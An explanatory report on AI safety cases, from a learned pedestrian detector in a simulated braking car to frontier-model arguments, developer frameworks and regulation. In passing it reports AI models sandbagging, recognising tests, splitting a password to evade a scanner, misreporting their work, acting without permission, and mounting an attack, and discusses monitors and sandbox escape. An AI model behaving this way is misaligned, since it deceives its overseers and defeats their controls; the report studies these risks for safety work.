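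The worker's result is more worrying. The paper labels this group "males", which suggests a difference between the sexes, but the worker is the only man in the verification data. The filter increased the number of images in which the component missed him from 54 to 2,600. All the extra misses the filter caused, for anyone, occurred within 50 metres. The three people went through the same scenarios, so the worker should appear in about a third of the close-range images. If so, the component missed him in 8% to 9% of the close-range images he appears in, above the 7% limit for pedestrians as a whole.

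The filter probably rejected the worker because it is designed to reject whatever looks unlike the training data, which contained nobody in work clothes. Once it rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so one mistake can stop the car from braking for a person at all. Borg and colleagues' log of expected errors covers children, partly visible pedestrians and the filter's poor performance at close range, but not the worker.

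A breakdown by condition is therefore useful only if somebody follows up on the results. The breakdown also depends on how the team scores each image. If the network finds a pedestrian but draws the box too loosely, SMIRK's scoring counts this as a false detection, even though braking would be right. With the filter on, most of the remaining false detections in the verification data were of this kind, and none involved the plain shapes. Borg and colleagues report that people new to the project found this hard to grasp, and recommend training for it.

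### The model in the simulated car

For the deployment stage, the team tested the whole braking system. Testing every combination of the pedestrian's position, speed, direction and appearance and the car's speed would have required 2,430 scenarios. The team chose 25 that together covered every pair of options, and added 13 with plain shapes. They also reran each scenario with its numbers randomly changed by up to 10%.

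The car braked for the pedestrian in all 25 original scenarios, at the first possible moment, and never braked for a shape. It still hit two of the pedestrians, but both collisions count as passes because the requirement was to begin braking. One woman started 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 11 metres per second to about 3 before hitting her. The other ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and it slowed only from 16 metres per second to 15.99 before hitting her. She and the car were about a second apart at those speeds, and Borg and colleagues do not explain why braking made so little difference.

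Borg and colleagues acknowledge that little of this carries over to a real road. Their simulator contains only what someone has added, so SMIRK has never encountered a deer, a road sign or a plastic bag. Every simulated person has the same radar signature. The team did not systematically study how the safety case would change for a real car, or for one with other driver-assistance systems, and they warn against ever installing SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also had to remove most of the record of which partner did what, because companies feared liability if their names appeared on a safety case.

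Yu and colleagues cite later applications of AMLAS and similar methods to the part of Baidu's Apollo driving software that predicts how other road users will move, and to vehicles that learn by trial and error.

### How the road-vehicle standards divide the work

A carmaker cannot rely on AMLAS alone, because several standards apply to the car around the learned component. The oldest is ISO 26262, from 2011, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The ratings determine how strict the development and testing must be, on a scale from A to D. In the braking car, ISO 26262 would cover a failed camera or a bug in the braking program, but it gives little help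 with a detector that misses a man in a dark coat without malfunctioning.

ISO 21448 covers that second kind of hazard, in which the system works as designed but the design is not good enough. The team looks for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun, and changes the design if the risk is too high. It then tests the system in known hazardous scenarios and searches for unknown ones until it judges the remaining risk small enough. The standard covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, but excludes deliberate attacks. Borg and colleagues used a draft of it alongside AMLAS and found that the two worked well together. The standard kept their attention on the whole system, and AMLAS specified the evidence for the learned part.

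ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of both standards to the AI in a vehicle. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers must derive safety requirements for the AI, manage the data sets from specification to maintenance, and argue that the AI is safe enough for its role in the car. It overlaps with AMLAS more than the other standards do. If the braking car's training images included too few wheelchair users, an assessor would expect the carmaker to have dealt with that gap under ISO/PAS 8800.

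UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is for vehicles that drive without a human supervising them. It requires a safety case that covers the whole vehicle, its maintenance and the people around it, and an independent assessment of that case. It lists many topics that the case must address, but doesn't set a pass mark for driving performance or require a particular technology. The case can include evidence produced under the ISO standards. UL 4600 would not cover the braking car, because a human drives it.

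These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. United Nations vehicle regulations have more direct force because many countries require cars to comply with them before sale. The braking car would come under Regulation 152, on automatic emergency braking, which includes track tests with a pedestrian dummy. Regulation 157 has applied since 2021 to automated driving systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Manufacturers of these systems have to pass tests and explain to the approval authority how they manage safety.

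In early 2026 a much broader UN regulation, covering automated driving in general, was in draft, and the responsible forum had scheduled a vote for June. Approval would centre on a safety case, in which the manufacturer would have to argue, with evidence, that the system presents no unreasonable risk. The authority would examine this case together with the company's safety management, track and road tests, and reports from vehicles in use. The regulation was to have two versions, one for countries where authorities approve vehicles before sale and one for those, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own.

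### A sound component in an unsafe car

The case of the woman hit at almost full speed illustrates the main objection to assuring a learned component separately. The detector found her in the first image where this was possible, so making it more accurate would not have helped. The fault lay elsewhere in the system, perhaps in the brakes, the car's permitted speed or the decision about when to act.

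Rueß and Burton explain more generally how such gaps arise. Engineers can specify something different from what people intend a system to do, because its surroundings are too varied to describe or because the task used to depend on human judgement. A component can then meet its specification without doing what people wanted. Rueß and Burton conclude that this leaves doubt about whether the statements in a safety case reflect the safety the system has achieved.

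Hawkins and colleagues accept that their guidance covers only the learned component, and they say that nobody should use it in isolation. The AMLAS argument includes an explicit assumption that the requirements passed down to the component are correct. The safety case for the whole system has to support that assumption. This is a fair answer about AMLAS, but it does not help a developer who has only the component's safety case.

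In 2022, York published a companion method for the whole system, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE). It has eight stages. The team first identifies where the system will operate and which situations there could become dangerous. It then decides how the system should behave in those situations, works out design requirements, and considers what happens if parts fail or the system leaves its intended surroundings. AMLAS fits inside this process wherever a component is learned. A team applying SACE to SMIRK would have to decide what the car should do about a pedestrian 20 metres ahead before assessing how reliably the network recognises one. The team might choose a lower speed or explicitly exclude the situation.

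The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which York researchers proposed in 2025, places SACE and AMLAS within a wider ethical argument. The developer's safety case also has to address who benefits from the system, who bears its risks, and concerns such as privacy and fairness. A system that is safe on average could still be unacceptable if it put construction workers at much greater risk than everyone else.

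Dong and colleagues offer a more quantitative reply. They use HAZOP and fault trees to turn a safety target for the whole system into a permitted failure rate for the learned component, then estimate the actual rate for inputs drawn from expected use. Suppose the target allows the braking car to hit one in every million pedestrians who enter its path. If drivers overlook one pedestrian in 100, independently of the system, automatic braking can fail in one encounter in 10,000 and still meet the target. If they overlook 34%, it can fail in only about one in 340,000. SMIRK's limit of 7% applies to single images, not whole encounters, so comparing it with either figure requires knowing how often misses come in a row. Dong and colleagues accept that there is no settled way to derive such targets, and they suggest comparison with human performance or with systems that do not use machine learning.

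None of these methods settles how much data is enough. Hawkins and colleagues show why with a system that recognises 43 road signs. If the team distinguishes seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight levels of obstruction, it has 16,856 combinations to cover. They acknowledge that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems, and require the team to identify the gaps and explain why those gaps do not matter. In practice, that explanation can easily be just an expert's opinion.

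Developers can sometimes test it by leaving a condition out of the training data, measuring how much worse the component performs in that condition, and using the result to judge how dangerous similar gaps might be. SMIRK's team did something close to this by keeping the construction worker out of the development data. The pedestrian detector alone missed him in fewer than one image in 1,000, but the filter the team had added for safety did not perform well on him.

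## Assuring a general-purpose model

The SMIRK team could write 20 data requirements because it had already decided that the car would drive on a rural road in daylight, with at most one pedestrian. Developers of frontier models cannot start this way. AMLAS derives a model's requirements from those of one whole system, but a frontier model is used in many products, most of which do not exist when training begins. One customer may use it to mark homework and another to write braking software.

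Even for a single use, a safe output is hard to define. A report of a pedestrian is correct if somebody is there. But when a language model explains a flaw in a water company's control software, the same explanation helps the company's engineers repair the flaw and helps a criminal exploit it, and the model usually cannot check who is asking.

A frontier developer also discovers its model's capabilities only after training it. Those capabilities can change after release, because users find better prompts and write better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task.

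Some users also want to cause harm. Somebody who wants a model's help with an attack will keep rewording the request, whereas pedestrians do not try to avoid being recognised by a detector. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, but a safety argument for a frontier model has to cover them.

### Four kinds of argument

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments a developer could make that a model is safe into four families. To illustrate these, they compare the model to a robber and ask why he will not steal a diamond.

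In an inability argument, developers claim that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, they concede that the model could cause a catastrophe if it were unrestricted, but claim that the restrictions on it will prevent one.

A trustworthiness argument claims that the model will not cause harm even if it could. The developer has to show that the model behaves well in a wide range of tests and will continue to do so in use. Clymer and colleagues see two main difficulties. Real use may differ from the tests, for instance because users together put far more effort into defeating the safeguards than the evaluators did. Some inputs that cause terrible behaviour may also be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear among millions of users.

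Clymer and colleagues suggest two ways round these difficulties. A developer could argue that the model would cause a catastrophe only if it were deliberately waiting for a good opportunity, and show that it is not waiting. Or the developer could argue that the model internally represents whether its actions are harmful, and find a way to read that representation. They expect both approaches to need fundamental research. Evaluation awareness makes the first more difficult, because a model that is waiting for an opportunity would have good reason to behave well in a test.

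In the last family of arguments, deference, a developer would rely on an AI adviser that judges the safety of other systems at least as well as people can, much as one might take the word of the head of the security service that the diamond is secure. But the developer would first need a trustworthiness argument to show that the adviser itself is honest.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the families in this order as models become more capable. They rate inability arguments based on capability tests as practical and potentially strong, but think they extend poorly to more powerful systems. A system that could do half the cognitive work in a large economy, by value, could probably also do some of the dangerous things, such as earning enough money online to pay for more copies of itself. None of the paper's 16 example arguments gets top marks for all three of practicality,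 strength and reach.

A complete case would combine several arguments. In the approach Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer first defines everything it wants to deploy, including the supporting software and the people who review flagged outputs. The reviewers of DeepMind's Gemini case were unsure what "the AI model" meant, and this step would have made that clear. The developer then replaces "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (its internal numbers) leaving the company's servers. It assesses each part of the system separately, for example an agent together with its monitor, and finally considers what the parts could do together.

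### From a risk model to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, used CAE to set out an inability argument about hacking, from the top claim down to the test results. The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They put no number on "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could yet measure a model's risk reliably enough to compare it with one, and a number would make the argument look more rigorous than it was.

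The argument separates conventional attacks from novel ones. Experts can list the conventional kinds and test whether a model helps with them. Nobody can test for attacks that no one has thought of, so for these the argument relies on the developer to watch for new attacks after release, revise the case when one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues point out that an attack could do harm before the developer responds, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer cannot withdraw a model it has already released for anyone to download.

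For conventional attacks, the developer writes a set of risk models, each of which combines a type of attacker, a method and a target. It then needs proxy tasks, which are safe to test and which predict whether the model could help with the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. These are easy to mark automatically because the player either finds the string or does not. The main example runs as follows:

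| Step | Claim | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure | Some methods of attack are secret, so the developer may have left out an important risk model |
| Proxy task | A model that could do this would also do well on the chosen exercises | The developer may have chosen exercises that its model does badly on |
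| Threshold | An apprentice's score marks the point at which the model becomes dangerous | People in a study may lack the motives and constraints of real attackers |
| Result | The model scores below the threshold | The testers may not have brought out everything the model can do |

Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the exercises with a search engine and 25% when they also have the model, while apprentices solve 40%. The model helps the non-experts a good deal, but the claim that it cannot uplift them still holds, because Goemans and colleagues define uplift as raising somebody to the next level of attacker. A reader who sees only "cannot uplift" in a summary could easily think the model gives no help.

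The developer also has to decide whether people or the model will perform the test tasks. In some trials, people use the model through a chat window. In others, the model works on its own as an agent, because an attacker with a little technical skill might build an agent that hacks better than they do.

The hardest part is showing that a low score reflects a lack of ability. Testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). To assess the risk from the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to give the model tools and scaffolding and to fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task). Testers should stop only when more effort brings little improvement, and independent reviewers should see the transcripts.

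Fine-tuning also makes sandbagging harder, because a model would have difficulty hiding an ability while its developers train it to use it. But this works only if the training examples are good, and a government may have better ones than the developers do, such as a private database of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds low enough to allow for this. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of each task as well, since a model that fails those has a margin of safety.

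Goemans and colleagues call the template a proof of concept and accept that some of its claims could be false. They assume a few steps without arguing for them, including that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score. Still, a developer that publishes only "our model scored below the threshold" relies on all the same steps without disclosing them.

### When the model gets better at hacking

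The argument fails once the model reaches the threshold. In the invented example, better scaffolding might take the non-experts from 25% to 45% without any change to the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could notice this and respond if someone repeats the test.

In practice, an inability argument fails earlier, when the developer can no longer rule the capability out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI could then no longer argue that Astra lacked them. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) considers a hypothetical model in the same position. The model may or may not be able to cause a catastrophe, so its developers need another kind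 of argument.

Developers also lose a testing shortcut as models become more capable. Goemans and colleagues propose testing the easiest risk models, reasoning that a model that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. Once the model can help with the basic attack, developers have to test the harder risk models separately and find expert hackers to provide the baselines. The shortcut also assumes that tasks that are harder for people are harder for models, which is not always true.

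The template compares levels of skill, but an attacker can also gain from volume. Suppose a model adds nothing to an apprentice's skill but lets the apprentice try 1,000 targets instead of 10. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the expected number of break-ins rises from 0.1 to 10. Goemans and colleagues list the effect of volume as a question for further research, together with attacks by AI systems acting on their own, which they considered speculative in 2024. Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents mounted such an attack in the Hugging Face incident.

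When a developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause harm, it has to rely more on how the model behaves. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of the model's behavior. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it would push ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

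### What the developers have committed to

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one with Critical capability could open up new routes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model, and at Critical it must also have them during development. Models below High don't trigger this requirement, so the case for their safety is an inability argument based on the capability tests, even if nobody writes it down.

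The framework fully covers only dangers that meet several criteria, one of which is that OpenAI considers them measurable. In 2025 those were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put sandbagging and undermining safeguards in a separate research category, for which it was still developing tests. This was honest about the state of the tests, but it meant that OpenAI made weaker commitments on the less measurable dangers. The 2026 case in which a model split a password to get past a scanner would fall into the research category, because the model was undermining a safeguard.

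OpenAI published guidelines for training at the end of September 2026, days after it paused the training of its most capable models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical half of the guidelines. It covers only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards it for good results.

Much of assuring a general-purpose model concerns what the model learns to do for a reward. If a task has a loophole and the grader rewards the model for using it, training teaches the model to cheat. OpenAI therefore wants AI agents and people to check the training tasks, and graders to penalise attempts to exploit them. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because the model could then learn to write reasoning that hides its intentions from a monitor. Developers should track how often the model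 recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.

To test containment, developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes with saved versions of the model they are training. They should also attack any service the model can reach, such as a stored copy of web pages. They should keep transcripts in storage that nobody can rewrite, so investigators can trust them later. A live monitor should catch as many bad actions as possible, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically before any harm results.

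The other half of the guidelines that thezvi outlines concerns people. Before a run, somebody writes a dissenting pre-mortem, which assumes that the run has gone wrong and explains how. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist must all approve the run. The company should list the risks that remain after all safeguards, and be able to pause a run or return to an earlier version of the model. Staff take more severe incidents to higher levels of management. Investigators then look for the root cause, examine how the company detected the problem and write a postmortem, and the company publishes the results.

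This is a considerable improvement on the published plans that Carlucci and colleagues examined, which named nobody to pause or restrict an AI system. With the written dissent, somebody also has the job of looking for defeaters before the run starts. thezvi would also let the board and ordinary technical staff say no. He wants the company to count any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. This is sensible because blocked attempts are far more common than successful ones and so provide much more information about the model.

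OpenAI does not claim that the guidelines amount to a safety case. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. thezvi doubts that even full compliance would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Most of the items are safeguards and procedures, and the developer would still need to state how much risk is acceptable and argue that the safeguards keep risk within that limit.

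Seven weeks later, on 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, it relies most on sandboxes and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the product. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

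The account shows that each stage needs different evidence. A successful sandbox test supports a claim about research but provides little evidence about a model that customers have connected to their email. OpenAI requires "sufficient" protection, but an outsider cannot dispute whether protection is sufficient without a definition of the word. OpenAI had been more specific about monitoring in August. According to Help Net Security, it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was false.

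Some outsiders will be able to test particular claims. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work it describes as complementing its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi lists the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it when staff used them, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The first three belong to a trustworthiness argument. All four are narrow enough for evidence to refute them, unlike the claim that "the model is aligned".

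*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a commitment from Anthropic's policy of that year to develop an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. The case would identify the most immediate risks and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels, which is close to the definition of a safety case. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. A risk report can serve as a safety case if it includes an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than only a list of dangers and safeguards.

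According to the 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind's framework requires a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council then review and approve the plan. OpenAI's guidelines assign the decision to three named posts, which makes it easier to tell afterwards who accepted a risk. All three companies keep the decision within their own governance.

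### Duties to test, to publish and to justify

A law can require a developer to test a model, to publish information about it, or to justify releasing it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) mainly requires developers to publish information. According to AESOP Academy (2026), large frontier developers must publish an annual framework explaining how they identify, reduce and govern catastrophic risks. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and tests. Publication lets outsiders compare a company's actions with its commitments, but a company can easily meet those commitments if it keeps them modest.

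The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a duty to justify. Developers who sign it submit a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, in which they must justify the claim that the model's systemic risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Both are among the main things a reviewer would look for in a safety case. But signing is voluntary, and developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They also do not have to wait for the office to accept the report, whereas nobody can run an oil platform in British waters until HSE has accepted the operator's safety case.

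OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices match both the Californian law and the European code. The framework applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might get round oversight. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues for a broader duty, under which developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. This duty would apply only to companies that make frontier models, not to those that build products on them. A product maker would therefore still need its own safety argument, much as a carmaker needs one for a car that contains an assured detector.

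OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). It also wants international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Such definitions would fill a gap, because a duty to justify achieves little if nobody has agreed what evidence is good enough.

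Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, later proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of shared capability thresholds. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

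Developers can track perplexity during training, before they know what a model can do. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity could still help decide when a developer must produce a safety case, but not which dangers the case should cover. The proposal also leaves open how to enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

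### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues argue that work on frontier safety cases has taken the name from older industries but not enough of the method. Clymer and colleagues, like others in the field, recommend safety cases partly because nuclear power and aviation use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that the record of those industries supports frontier safety cases only if they use the techniques that produced it. Otherwise, frontier safety cases are a new and untried method, and their supporters should call them something else.

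Their main complaint is about timing. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they scrap the system. Clymer and colleagues focus on the decision to deploy, and say only that their framework could be adapted to decisions about training. The cyber template has the same focus, although Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that earlier decisions matter too. A case that starts after training can record that testers found no dangerous ability, but it can hardly show that the developer removed dangerous material from the training data or considered whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

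Feakins and colleagues also object to how the field treats organisations. They read a paper by Hilton and colleagues as implying that evidence about a company's culture matters only for less capable systems. They suggest instead that people need a safe organisation most when the system is powerful and hard to understand. The Tempe crash supports this view, since several of its causes lay in how Uber ran its test programme.

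The definition of harm is also a problem. Clymer and colleagues restrict their cases to catastrophes, such as events that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask how this restriction would treat a fault that causes harm on every scale. If a developer has trained a model towards slightly the wrong goal, it would be odd to call this a hazard only once the expected damage passes a billion dollars, and somebody would have to decide where to set the threshold.

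One of their smaller objections is that the cyber template supports its claim about novel attacks with evidence but no argument connecting the two, which is a fault in CAE. They also criticise Clymer and colleagues for proposing that regulators turn parts of safety cases into fixed rules, arguing that a safety case should change with the system. This second objection is less convincing, because older industries use both safety cases and fixed rules. Carmakers, for example, have to pass fixed track tests for automatic emergency braking.

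In the proposed alternative, a GSN diagram starts from the goal that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact and divides it between two hazardous events: the model helps somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each event, the developer argues separately about what it did during development, at deployment and afterwards.

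In their weapons example, the model's knowledge comes from its training data, which they consider too large for anyone to remove all the relevant material. The developer therefore uses people's ratings to train the model to refuse, then trains it to reason about safety rules before it answers. Whoever owns the remaining risk may then accept it, along with side effects such as a more flattering model, and readers of the record can see who accepted what.

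The available evidence does not show how large the remaining risk is. Feakins and colleagues draw on research on frontier AI, much of which relies on the kind of tests they criticise. For scheming, they cite OpenAI's training against covert actions, which may have seemed to work partly because the models recognised that they were being tested. A developer that followed their structure would have a better-organised safety case, but no stronger evidence to support it.

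Extreme harm is hard to fit into a risk assessment. If risk combines probability and severity, even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the risk infinite. One suggestion is that the British rule of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable eases this problem. But if the harm counts as infinite, the rule justifies every precaution whatever its cost, including never building the model. It is therefore not useful until someone assigns the harm a finite value.

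AI researchers usually reply that the science is too young for the older methods. Goemans and colleagues say that a complete safety case for a frontier model did not seem feasible in 2024, and that the biggest difficulty is knowing whether an analysis has covered everything. A nuclear engineer knows what a reactor is for and has decades of records on how pumps fail, but nobody has comparable records for a model that is a few months old and can do things its predecessor could not. Feakins and colleagues concede part of this. They expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI, and say nobody has settled which hazards a developer should analyse or which standards its requirements should come from.

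The field's youth justifies the lack of reliable failure rates, but not a developer's failure to record why it chose its training data, who approved a run or what dissenters said, because keeping those records requires no scientific advance. OpenAI's September guidelines, which came after the critique, call for several of these records during training. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise define a safety case as an argument about a particular training or deployment context.

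According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, wants AI companies to have layered protection like that of nuclear plants and busy airports. He also wants a new science for keeping autonomous systems under control.

### Numbers and proofs

Some researchers want a quantified risk model as well as a structured argument in words. A risk model breaks a route to harm into steps and estimates each one. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use an AI model for a serious cyberattack, one in 50 gets useful help despite the safeguards, and one in 100 of those carries out a successful attack as a result. The AI model would then cause 0.2 extra attacks a year, or an average of one every five years.

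Such a model addresses Ziosi and colleagues' objection that capability thresholds are used as a proxy for risk. It shows how much a safeguard helps, since halving the share of people who get past it halves the number of attacks. It also lets a developer add up risks that each look acceptable on their own. Clymer and colleagues similarly let developers assign probabilities to the claims in a safety case and combine them, with perhaps a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment being acceptable.

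Most of the estimates would be guesses. If the success rate in the example could be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 10, the final estimate ranges from one attack in 50 years to two a year. This is why Goemans and colleagues declined to set a numerical threshold. The exercise can still be useful if the developer publishes the range, because it shows which guess most needs better evidence.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes giving a system a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee might be a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

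For the braking car, the world model might contain equations for the car's motion and a limit on how fast pedestrians move. The specification might be that a car travelling below a certain speed never hits a pedestrian who was in plain view at 40 metres. The world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where it has to simplify, it should overestimate the danger.

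For a general-purpose model, the world model would have to cover what people do with the answers, and the specification would have to define harm for every use. Feakins and colleagues doubt that mathematical proof can work for large general-purpose networks, since engineers have long questioned its practicality even for modest software. The approach looks more promising for narrow systems, or for simple programs that limit what a larger model can do. Even there, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. A proof based on the assumption that nobody runs faster than 15 kilometres an hour does not cover a teenager sprinting for a bus.

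## Judging how much confidence the argument deserves

A reviewer of the braking car's safety case will usually find many claims that are each probably true, and seldom one that is plainly false. The reviewer has to decide whether the claims together give enough confidence to sell the car.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose the top claim depends on ten lower claims, all of which must be true, and the reviewer is 95% confident of each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If the reviewer does not know how the claims are related, the probability is only guaranteed to be at least 50%. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false cannot be more than ten times 5%, and it is that high only if no two claims can be false together. If instead a single mistake would make all ten false, and nothing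 else could make any of them false, the reviewer can be 95% confident in all ten.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) did this arithmetic on a small part of Goemans and colleagues' argument about hacking. The claim was that a developer would take its model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack, by detecting the attack within a day, revising its safety case within five more and shutting the model down within another. Using confidence figures invented for illustration, they got about 20% confidence in the claim by multiplying and zero by adding the doubts. To reach 95%, the reviewer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, which they expect to be extremely difficult, and a full safety case has many more components. They say that adding the doubts assumes independence, but the result is a valid lower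 limit however the claims are related.

A false claim in the safety case does not mean that the car is unsafe, only that the argument no longer shows it to be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, allow for this with a simple formula:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in a carmaker's safety argument. The car has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure per journey if the argument is right and a one-in-1,000 chance if it is wrong. The overall risk is then about 51 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Improving the one-in-a-million figure tenfold would barely change the overall risk, so the carmaker would do better to look for mistakes in the argument.

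### Combining the argument with tests

A good argument can reduce the amount of testing a system needs. Suppose a system either never fails or fails once in 100 uses, and that before testing the reviewer has confidence c that it never fails. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the reviewer's confidence after n tests without a failure:

c / (c + (1 − c) × 0.99^n)

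A reviewer who starts at 50% confidence needs 293 clean tests to reach 95%. A reviewer who starts at 90% needs only 75, and one who starts at 10% needs 512. A single failure reduces the confidence to zero, however good the argument was.

The reviewer must justify the starting figure, which statisticians call the prior. The justification can come from the hazard analysis, proofs about the hand-written code or the record of similar systems, but not from the 75 tests, because that would count the same evidence twice. A prior of 90% means that among systems with arguments this good, about nine in ten turn out never to fail. Nobody has records that would support such a figure for language models, and a developer short of time has an obvious reason to choose a high one.

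The example also makes passing the tests look more informative than it is, because it allows only two possibilities. Suppose the alternative to a perfect system is one that fails once in 10,000 uses. Such a system would pass 293 tests about 97% of the time, so passing them raises the reviewer's confidence that the system is perfect only from 50% to 50.7%.

Conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely by researchers at City, University of London, guards against a convenient choice of alternatives. Reviewers state only a belief they can defend, such as 50% confidence that the system never fails, and then calculate the least favourable way to distribute the other 50% across possible failure rates. The worst case is an intermediate rate, because the tests would probably have exposed a very high one and a very low one does little harm. After 300 clean tests, the worst case is a system that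 fails about once in 235 uses, which has a 28% chance of passing them all. On that assumption, the chance that the next use fails is about one in 1,100. The original assumption of one failure in 100 uses would have given one in 2,100, making the system look about twice as reliable.

A prior of 90% improves the worst case to about one in 7,600. A stronger argument therefore leads to a better result, but the method provides no check on whether the reviewer's 90% was justified. Like the zero-failure bound, it also requires tests that resemble real use. For a learned component, the reviewer would have to start from a weaker claim, since nobody can believe that a pedestrian detector never misses anyone. The reviewer might instead begin with some confidence that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000.

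### Methods that produce a number

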